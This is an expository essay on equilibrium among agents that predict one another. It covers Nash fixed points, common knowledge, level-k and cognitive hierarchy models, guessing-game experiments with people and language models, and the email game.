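# Stable equilibria among agents that model one another

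## The problem of predicting an agent that is predicting you

Game theory studies decisions in which the outcome for each agent depends on what the others choose. Each agent therefore does better if it can predict the others. When they all try to do this, one agent's prediction depends on another's, which depends in turn on the first, and it is not obvious that the reasoning ever ends. Economists studied this problem first, and computer scientists took it up later, partly because a program, unlike a person, can sometimes read its opponent's source code.

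Suppose two programs, A and B, each receive the other's code and must output heads or tails. Each runs the other to see what it will output, then picks the best reply. When A runs B, B first runs A, so the simulated A starts another copy of B, which starts another copy of A, and so on. Each copy can pick its action only after the simulation inside it finishes, and none ever does, so neither program halts. A faster computer would only run through more copies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point to a comic version in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

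The programs would still fail if they used a cleverer method than brute simulation. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two deterministic machines that predict each other correctly, by whatever means, in a game where the first wins if their outputs match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first machine outputs heads. The second predicts this and outputs tails. But the first predicts that too and outputs tails, which contradicts the assumption that it outputs heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

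So the calculation never ends, and no pair of definite outputs exists for it to reach. Programmers can fix the endless calculation fairly easily, for instance by giving each program a small chance of acting without simulating anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this method. The lack of a definite answer is the deeper problem, and game theorists deal with it by changing what counts as an answer.

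### Equilibrium as a fixed point

In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. A player can choose a single action, which is a pure strategy, or let chance pick with probabilities she fixes in advance, which is a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what she expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

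The game the two machines were playing is matching pennies. Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Rowena wins if the sides match, Colin wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. (In each cell Rowena's payoff comes first.)

| | Colin: heads | Colin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Rowena: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, since the loser in every cell would rather have shown the other side. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies. Nash proved that an equilibrium strategy can give positive probability only to best responses, so a player who mixes must expect the same payoff from each action she mixes. If Colin shows heads with probability q, Rowena expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails, which are equal only when q is one half. The same calculation for Colin shows that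 Rowena must also show heads with probability one half. In the game's only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and expects a payoff of 0.5.

The prisoner's dilemma works quite differently.

| | Colin: cooperate | Colin: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Rowena: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Colin cooperates, Rowena gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her whatever he does (it "strictly dominates" cooperation), and since he faces the same payoffs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Neither player needs to predict the other, so the circle of predictions doesn't arise. A player does need a prediction if she thinks her choice and her opponent's are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*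 (2015) gives the example of a player who believes that the other will match whatever she does. Cooperation may well be rational for her.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His proof treats best response as a map from each combination of strategies, one per player, to all the combinations in which every player best-responds to it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a combination that appears in its own output. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) calls such a combination "self-countering". The proof relies on two properties of the map. First, any random mixture of two best responses to the same input is also a best response to it. Second, if a sequence of inputs and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limiting response is a best response to the limiting input. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani,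 a map with these properties on the space of mixed strategies must have a fixed point.

This resolves the circularity without requiring anyone to reason through it step by step. Rowena's and Colin's strategies are best responses to each other, which anyone can check directly without simulating one player simulating the other. The proof doesn't show how Rowena and Colin would come to hold the beliefs that make those strategies sensible.

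### What the players have to know

Rowena may believe that Colin will show heads. She may also believe that he expects heads from her, which is a higher-order belief, or a belief about a belief. She can also have a view on what he thinks she expects of him, he can have a view on that, and the levels can continue indefinitely. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is much weaker, requiring only that everyone knows the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge was a 1967 technical report by Friedell, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in 1969.

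Two players such as Rowena and Colin can be in equilibrium without common knowledge, even though each chooses based on what they expect the other to do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) treats a mixed strategy as a conjecture, the probabilities one player assigns to the other's actions, so neither player has to randomize. It shows that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational (picks a best response to his or her own beliefs), and knows the other's conjecture. "Know" here means "assign probability 1 to".

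The proof starts from what Colin knows: that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are, and what she conjectures about him. Any action he thinks she might choose must therefore be a best response to her conjecture. The same argument applies to Rowena's conjecture about Colin. Every action with positive probability in either conjecture is then a best response to the other conjecture, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium by definition. In matching pennies, both conjectures must assign probability one half to heads. Rowena may already have settled on heads, since the probability in Colin's conjecture describes his uncertainty about her choice.

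Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. But their examples show that equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if any one condition is dropped. Games with three or more players require much stronger conditions. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must share a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

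Common knowledge of rationality guarantees less than people often suppose when they treat it as the founding assumption of game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common belief in rationality ensures only that players avoid strictly dominated actions, then any actions that become dominated once those are removed, and so on until no more can be removed. This process solves the prisoner's dilemma in one round, but it removes nothing in matching pennies, where Rowena wins if the coins match and Colin wins if they differ. Rowena can show heads because she is sure Colin will show heads. She may think he will do so because he expects tails from her, and that he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him. She would expect tails from him if she thought he expected heads from her. That last belief fits her actual choice, so the same reasoning can repeat forever.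 Rowena can therefore be wrong about what Colin will do even though both players are rational and every belief in the chain treats them as rational.

Common knowledge of rationality is not necessary for equilibrium either. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a coordination game in which two players, Rowena and Colin, each get 2 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they mismatch. Each knows that the other will pick the poorer action, so both pick it, which is an equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is a probability of one half that Colin is unsure what she will do and is choosing irrationally. The equilibrium doesn't require her to be sure he is rational, because she is right about his action.

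All of this depends on correct beliefs, and critics have asked how players could form them if they choose at the same time. Aumann and Brandenburger offer the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on customers' bargaining, and so knows his conjecture about her. They add that they do not want to make too much of the story. It shows how modest the theorem is, because the buyer learns the conjecture from outside the game and could not have learned it from the game itself.

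### Near-peers

How hard it is to form correct beliefs depends heavily on who is modelling whom. Suppose Colin uses a fixed program to play matching pennies against Rowena. The program doesn't model her, and she has its code and a computer fast enough to run it. She runs it to the end, sees his move and wins 1 in every round. Only she is predicting, so there is no circularity, and she faces an ordinary optimisation problem. Colin's best option is to flip a coin whose result she can't predict, which brings his average payoff back to 0.5.

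Near-peers are agents of comparable modelling ability, so they cannot both fully predict each other. Computability theory has an exact counterpart to the difference between predicting a weaker agent and predicting a near-peer. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary machines but cannot, in general, predict another machine that also has one. Giving both players a halting oracle therefore recreates the original problem between more powerful machines. The reflective oracle in the paper's title is a different device, which avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues also quote the economist Ken Binmore, who argued that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the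 game itself.

People seldom face an opponent whose decision process they can run. In the level-k models of behavioural economics, each player reasons one step further than the opponent she imagines. She therefore believes she can predict her opponent well, but an opponent who reasons as far as she does may believe the same about her. Designers of learning agents face a version of this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) criticises standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, for treating the agent as separate from its environment. If the environment contains other agents, an accurate model of it has to include their beliefs about the agent doing the modelling.

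### Four tests of stability

Whether near-peers settle into a stable pattern depends on whether an equilibrium exists, whether the agents can reach it, whether it resists deviation, and whether it tolerates small errors in belief. An equilibrium can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Existence is the easiest test to pass, at least in finite games, where Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. In other games, existence has to be shown separately. When the strategies are programs, for example, Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined for programs that never halt against each other, so a careless choice of strategies may produce no outcome.

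An equilibrium is reachable if the agents would get to it from where they start. Wyeth and colleagues object that the classical theory assumes players choose an equilibrium, without explaining why they would learn to play any particular one. Suppose Rowena and Colin play repeatedly and each best-responds to the other's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reach mutual defection after one round from any start. In matching pennies, they go from heads–heads to heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads, and then repeat the cycle forever. Each wins two rounds in four, so the average payoff is what the equilibrium would give, though neither is playing the equilibrium strategy. The essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes a biological example, the side-blotched lizard, whose three kinds of male each beat one of the others, so that their numbers rise and fall in turn.

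By definition, no player gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium. Resistance to deviation also requires that something pull a stray player back. In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates alone does worse, as a driver does by moving to the wrong side of the road. Likewise, Rowena's payoff drops from 1 to 0 if she switches to cooperating while Colin defects. The equilibrium of matching pennies is only weak. When Colin plays heads and tails with equal probability, Rowena gets 0.5 whether she does the same or always shows heads, so her own payoffs give her no reason to stay at one half. Only the prospect that Colin will notice a change might keep her there. Weak equilibria can still persist in a population. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. It must be a best response to itself, and if a rare mutant does equally well against it, it must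 do better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

Tolerance of small errors concerns what happens when beliefs are nearly right. In the prisoner's dilemma, Rowena should defect whatever she believes Colin will do. Mutual defection therefore passes all four tests, even though it gives each player 1 when both could have had 3. In matching pennies, a tiny error can change Rowena's behaviour completely. If she believes Colin shows heads 51% of the time, her only best response is to show heads every time instead of tossing a coin.

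Her payoff is much less sensitive. If both players show heads 51% of the time, neither could gain more than about 0.01 by switching. Their strategies therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy. In the coordination game from Aumann and Brandenburger's example, Rowena should stay with the poorer action as long as she thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that Colin will pick the better one, so moderate doubt about his action doesn't change her best choice. The effect of doubt about his beliefs is harder to bound, because she may be relying on those beliefs to predict his action.

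## Guessing games: how far people reason about their equals

In most games an observer can't tell how far a player has thought about her opponent, because several chains of reasoning lead to the same action. Economists often avoid this problem by using a game in which each further step of reasoning leads to a different number. The players simultaneously choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize. The game is called "guess 2/3 of the average" or the beauty contest. The second name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

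Nash's existence theorem doesn't cover this game because players have infinitely many possible guesses, but the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0. If anyone guesses above 0, two-thirds of the average is below the highest guess, so whoever made the highest guess could improve her chances by lowering it.

A player can also get to 0 by elimination. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and there is no point in guessing above that. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on. Each step relies on one more layer of belief about the other players' rationality, so reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality.

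Level-k reasoning instead starts from random guesses and stops after a few steps. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players by guessing two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and therefore guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.) Every player above level 0 responds sensibly to her belief that everyone else is exactly one level below her, but that belief is probably wrong.

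### Nagel's experiment

Nagel (1995) ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people for *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. After every round, Nagel wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard. Four groups (67 people) aimed for two-thirds of the average, three aimed for half the average, and three aimed for four-thirds of the average.

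In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average guess was 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Nagel sorted the guesses into bands around the level-k numbers and bands in between. Almost half fell around levels 1 and 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The same was true when the target was half the average, although levels 1 and 2 then correspond to 25 and 12.5. This is good evidence that people start from 50 and multiply, because the guesses would have clustered at different numbers if people had started from 100 and eliminated.

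The best guess in that first round was about 25, close to the level 2 guess. Roughly a quarter of the players guessed in that range, so they played almost optimally. Someone who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

Guesses then fell quickly, from medians of 33, 35, 28 and 33 in the four groups in the first round to 10, 3, 8 and 8 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that people were learning to reason more deeply. When she measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, level 2 was still the most common level in every round, with 31% of guesses in the second round and 48% in the fourth. The guesses fell mostly because the starting point fell. Nagel preferred an explanation that requires hardly any reasoning about others, in which a player who went too high relative to the last average cuts further next time, and a player who went too low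 cuts less. On average, 73% of the changes made by players who hadn't won fitted this rule. So a group can approach equilibrium even though most of its members never think more than two or three steps ahead.

### A population of different levels

A strange feature of the level-k model is that deeper thinkers have worse beliefs. A level-5 player is sure that everyone else is at level 4, when most of the room is at level 2 or below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that a player at level k instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

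f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the mean level. The formula follows from assuming that each further step of reasoning is harder than the last, so that the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players is τ/k and shrinks as k rises. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her, but thinks that they make up everyone else. The share of others she believes to be at level h is therefore

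g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the mean level is 1.5. Then 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player rescales these shares to add up to 100%, so she thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. The same calculation gives the guesses for higher levels.

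| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the last column level off at about 22.3 and never get near 0. The average guess in the population is about 33.5. A very deep thinker knows almost exactly what the population looks like, so she guesses two-thirds of that average. This gives her a good chance of winning, and she would gain nothing by thinking further.

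Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to 24 sets of guessing-game data. The estimated mean level averaged 1.61 across the sets, with a median of 1.30, but varied a lot between groups. Chief executives guessed 37.9 on average, which implies a mean level of 1.0, slightly below the 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds. The mean level was 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The game theorists were playing against other game theorists and had reason to expect low guesses, so their higher level doesn't show that they are cleverer than the chief executives.

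The model also assumes that no player thinks anyone else reasons as far as she does, which matters a great deal for near-peers. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried letting players recognise others at their own level, but players at the same level must then predict one another correctly, so each level needs its own fixed point. This brings back the circularity that the model was meant to avoid, and this version fitted worse in the five data sets they tried.

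A player may also misjudge the levels below her. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, suggest that people mostly see others who reason roughly as deeply as they do. In their model, a level-k player multiplies the weight of each lower level h by r^(k−h), where r lies between 0 and 1. The model matches the cognitive hierarchy when r is 1 and approaches the level-k model as r approaches 0. If the true mean level is 1.5 and r is one half, the level-2 player thinks that only 25% of the others are at level 0, and guesses 25 instead of the 26.7 she would guess under the cognitive hierarchy. Very deep thinkers act as though the mean level were 1.5 divided by r, or 3, and further reasoning does not correct the mistake. The result is theoretical, but it gives a plausible reason why people surrounded by near-peers might overestimate the sophistication of everyone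 else.

### Correct beliefs and noisy choices

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes the opposite compromise. Players in a cognitive hierarchy choose the best response to mistaken beliefs, whereas players in a quantal response equilibrium have correct beliefs and sometimes choose badly. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, a player chooses action a with probability

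P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ_b e^(λU(b))

where U(a) is the payoff she expects from a, given the probabilities with which the others actually choose, and the sum runs over all her actions. When λ is 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always best-responding. Each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so this is a fixed point, just as a Nash equilibrium is.

An uneven version of matching pennies shows the difference. The winner normally gets 2 and the loser 1, but Rowena gets 8 if both coins show heads.

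| | Colin: heads | Colin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: heads** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Rowena: tails** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Rowena still shows heads half the time, because her probabilities have to make Colin indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed. Colin adjusts instead, showing heads only one time in eight. But when Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a game with these payoff ratios in 2001, 96% of the people in Rowena's position chose the action with the big prize.

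Quantal response equilibrium explains much of this. With λ equal to 1, Rowena shows heads 84% of the time and Colin 34%. His mistakes lead him to show heads much more often than one time in eight, which makes heads the better choice for her. Level-k reasoning explains the same behaviour differently. A level-1 Rowena thinks Colin is tossing a coin, so she expects 4.5 from heads and 1.5 from tails. The theories differ on whether her belief about Colin is correct, and we can't tell from her choice alone which theory is right.

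Correct beliefs seem a less natural assumption in the first round of a guessing game. If players knew the average but chose noisily, their guesses would scatter around the target, and they would have no reason to cluster separately near 33 and 22. Critics also object that quantal response equilibrium can fit any set of choices if the theorist is free to choose the pattern of errors, so its predictions depend heavily on the formula above.

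### When more steps lead to an equilibrium

In the guessing game, the best response to an average of x is 2x/3. Each step of reasoning therefore shrinks the gap to the equilibrium by a third, and after ten steps the guess is below 1. Errors shrink by the same proportion, so a player who misjudges the average by 3 will be only 2 away from the best guess.

Whether players can reach the equilibrium at 0 by best-responding depends on the multiplier. When the target is four-thirds of the average, everyone guessing 0 is still an equilibrium in a group of this size, but each step of reasoning leads away from it. A level-1 player guesses 66.7, a level-2 player guesses 88.9, and players at higher levels guess 100. Everyone guessing 100 is the other equilibrium. In Nagel's three groups with this target, 68% of players guessed exactly 100 in the fourth round.

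In matching pennies, reasoning at successively higher levels produces the same endless cycle as best-responding to the opponent's last move, and never reaches the equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads with probability one half. The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to measure levels of reasoning, also has a cycle. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. *General Social Agents* (2025) explains that a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on down to 11 at level 9. The best response to 11 is 20, which restarts the cycle. A player wants to be exactly one level above her opponent, because she gets no bonus if she is two levels above.

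A mixture of levels can break such cycles. Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Suppose the market has room for 70% of them, so a firm that enters earns 1 if no more than 70% enter and nothing otherwise, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. In the level-k model, level-1 firms expect half the others to enter, so they enter. Level-2 firms expect everyone else to enter, so they stay out. Level-3 firms expect nobody else to enter, so they enter, and higher levels keep alternating. In a cognitive hierarchy with a mean level of 1.5, level-2 firms still stay out, since they expect 80% of the others to enter. But level-3 firms expect only 55% to enter, so they enter, and all higher levels do the same. In total about 64% of firms enter, which is close to the equilibrium of 70% even though no firm has accurate beliefs about the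 others. In experiments, entry is also close to equilibrium, even when people play only once and can't communicate.

In the ordinary guessing game, the equilibrium at 0 is stable once players reach it. Anyone who deviates alone loses her share of the prize, so the equilibrium is strict. Small doubts about the others change the best guess only slightly. With 15 players, if Rowena thinks that one of the others will guess 10 and the rest 0, she can win the whole prize by guessing 0.5. But people's doubts about a roomful of strangers are not small.

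### Changing the opponent

A player who guesses 33 may be unable to reason any further, or she may be able to but think that the others won't. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, tried to separate these explanations by varying the opponents. Their subjects were 329 undergraduates, who guessed in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Some played against one another. Others faced seven economics graduate students and were told that these opponents had training in such games. A third set faced seven computers that chose numbers at random.

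| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Near level 1 | Near level 2 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 49% | n/a | n/a |

Undergraduates guessed 6.5 lower on average against graduate students than against each other, and a tenth of them guessed below 1, which none did against their peers. Both groups of undergraduates came from first-year classes at New York University, which doesn't sort its classes by grades, so the difference is much more likely to come from their beliefs than from their ability. The average guesses against undergraduates and against computers were nearly the same, but the guesses against computers were much less spread out. Anyone who can reason at least one step should guess about 32 against computers that guess at random, and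 about half the students guessed near that.

In a fourth version, each of 54 students made eight guesses, for groups ranging from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. But Agranov and colleagues found that a little over half of the students seemed to be guessing at random, and only the rest adjusted their guesses to the group.

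So both explanations are right, for different people. About half the students could reason at least one step and chose how far to go according to who they were facing. The other half showed little sign of strategic reasoning, even when a computer made the problem easy. The experiment can't show that they were incapable of it, because the sessions took less than ten minutes at the start of a lecture and some students may not have bothered.

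A two-player version of the game is a purer test of ability. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so guessing 0 can never lose and beliefs about the opponent don't matter. In data that Camerer and colleagues collected, 24 students at the California Institute of Technology guessed 21.7 on average, and 0 was their most common guess. At nearby Pasadena City College, 24 students averaged 54.2, which a low opinion of the opponent can't explain.

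People also adjust to artificial opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used the two-player version to identify strong strategic reasoners, then compared people's guesses against other people with their guesses against language models. People guessed lower against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0, and the strong reasoners accounted for most of the change.

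Effort may matter as well as ability and belief. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta 2014; final version 2016) models a player who takes another step of reasoning only if the possible gain is worth the mental effort. The effort required depends on her ability and training, and the gain depends on the stakes. This limits how far she understands the game, but she needn't play at that limit. If she can reason four steps and thinks her opponent will stop at one, she should play as a level-2 player. If she thinks her opponent can reason further than she can follow, she can only play at her own limit. In their experiment, on a variant of the 11–20 game, people played at higher levels when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated. Camerer and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, where raising the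 stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated mean level.

David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, came closest to testing near-peers directly. They gave students a test of abstract reasoning and then had them guess 0.7 of the average for ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Each student knew whether the other two had scored in the top or bottom half. High scorers guessed closer to 0, reached equilibrium more often and earned more. They also reasoned further against other high scorers, while low scorers played at about the same level whoever they faced. Being evenly matched therefore isn't enough to bring players to equilibrium, and it helps most when they can reason several steps and know that the others can too.

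Another way to separate ability from belief is to ask people what they expect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) fits levels both to the strategies people choose for a whole repeated game and to their beliefs about others' strategies. A level-1 player should then believe that every strategy is equally likely and choose the best response to that belief. But asking may change how far people reason. In some of Camerer and colleagues' data, people who had to state their beliefs about others reasoned further.

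### Language models

Researchers have now run many of these experiments on language models, partly to see whether models can stand in for human subjects. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, under 360 combinations of settings. These settings included model size (from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters), output randomness, the numerical precision of the weights, prompt wording, and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. Most of the statistical analysis concerns a public goods game, but Teo also ran a one-shot guessing game with a target of two-thirds.

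Human guesses are spread over several levels, but each Qwen model gave nearly all its guesses at one or two numbers. Making the output more random only widened the peaks around those numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model almost always answered 44.4, the number left after two rounds of elimination from 100, which is a poor guess against almost any group of people. Teo concludes that larger models reason at higher levels. The guessing game provides only thin evidence for this, because the comparison leaves out two of the six models, and chance alone would put the other four in the predicted order one time in 24. One of the omitted models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 0.9 when its weights were stored at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit. Since rounding the weights changes the average this much, the guesses probably don't measure reasoning depth.

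These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones behave differently. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which the frontier models of the time guessed around 18, while people averaged 37. The target for a group that averages 37 is about 25, so these models expected their opponents to guess lower than people do. But *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), which tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same game, found that most of the advanced models guessed lower when told their opponents were AI systems than when told they were people. The paper interprets this as a form of self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the models had learned that people don't guess 0, which is well documented in their training text.

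To reduce the effect of such memorised results, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) used games in which each level up to at least 9 corresponds to a different action. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt either described how deeply the opponent reasoned or gave 30 of the opponent's past moves, from which the model had to infer that depth. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, using the least noisy set of past moves.

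| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| 11–20 game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in each game when told its opponent's level. Its individual steps were nearly always correct, but it tended to stop one step too soon when the required level was above 4. The other three models could usually follow a chain of up to ten steps, far more than most people manage. Limited depth was less of a problem for the models than judging their opponent's level. All four did badly in two of the games when they had to work out the level themselves, and they tended to reason several steps too far against an opponent who wasn't reasoning at all.

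Deeper reasoning also helps little where the equilibrium is mixed. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models the uneven version of matching pennies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. With reasoning switched on and Rowena's prize at 8, they chose the action with the big prize in 95% to 99.7% of cases, much as people do. With the prize at 2, so that both actions pay the same against a coin-tossing opponent, they nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first, as would a level-1 player who breaks ties by position. In Colin's position, most of the models chose heads less often when Rowena's prize rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed when it rose again to 8, although the equilibrium probability halves. That also fits a low level of reasoning, since the best response to a Rowena who always shows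 heads is the same at both prizes. A random number generator helped the models follow probabilities specified in the prompt, but most were still exploitable in the game itself because they chose the wrong probabilities.

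## The email game: when almost common knowledge is not enough

People in guessing games seldom reason more than two or three steps ahead, and those who do rarely benefit. In the email game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, unlimited reasoning keeps two perfectly rational players from carrying out a joint attack that would benefit both, even after a hundred messages confirming that the enemy is weak.

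Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives a version with simple payoffs. Rowena and Colin are generals in different places who face the same enemy, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each decides alone whether to attack. A general who holds back gets 0, and anyone who attacks a strong enemy gets −2. Against a weak enemy the payoffs are:

| | Colin: attack | Colin: hold back |
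|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: attack** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Rowena: hold back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, a joint attack would be a strict equilibrium, since a general who dropped out would get 0 instead of 1. Both generals holding back would be another. A general should attack if she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to attack.

Only Rowena learns how strong the enemy is. If it is weak, her computer sends Colin a message. His computer automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. The generals can't influence the exchange. Each sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and then decides. If ε is 1% and the enemy is weak, the computers send 100 messages on average, including the lost one.

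### The induction

Rowena holds back if the enemy is strong. If Colin has received nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first message went missing. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + ε), or 99%, so he holds back too.

Now suppose Rowena knows that the enemy is weak, and her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Her message may have gone missing, which had probability ε. Or it may have arrived and Colin's reply gone missing, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message went missing is therefore

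ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1 / (2 − ε)

which is slightly more than one half. If it did, Colin has received nothing and is holding back. So the chance that he attacks is below one half, when she needs two-thirds, and she holds back despite knowing that the enemy is weak.

After receiving one message, Colin knows that the enemy is weak, but he has heard nothing since his reply. He thinks it more likely than not that the reply went missing, in which case Rowena is in the position just described and is holding back, so he holds back too. The same argument applies to Rowena after her second message, to Colin after his second, and so on, so neither general ever attacks, however many messages arrive.

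Making the messages more reliable doesn't help, because it only moves 1/(2 − ε) closer to one half. Changing the payoffs can help. If a joint attack gave each general a payoff of 3, a general would need only a 40% chance that the other would attack to make attacking worthwhile. Rowena could then attack whenever the enemy was weak, and Colin whenever he had received a message. The induction works only because attacking is too risky for a general who thinks the other is about equally likely to attack or hold back.

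*Faulty Communication* shows that coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players, who meet publicly but never all at once.

### How fragile equilibrium can be

Each message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. Suppose Rowena's computer has sent two messages and Colin's has sent one. Both generals know that the enemy is weak, and each knows that the other knows. But Colin can't tell whether his reply arrived, so he doesn't know that Rowena knows that he knows. After a hundred messages, the first such gap is about a hundred layers up. Yet the joint attack, which is an equilibrium under common knowledge, is still not one here. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, since knowledge to any finite order is not enough to sustain it.

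Neither general gains by unilaterally abandoning the joint attack, and each would still attack despite a fair amount of doubt about whether the other will. But the joint attack fails when the doubt concerns beliefs about beliefs. A doubt a hundred levels up affects what one general would do in a situation that both know has not arisen. That affects what the other would do in a slightly less remote situation, and so on down to the choice they actually face.

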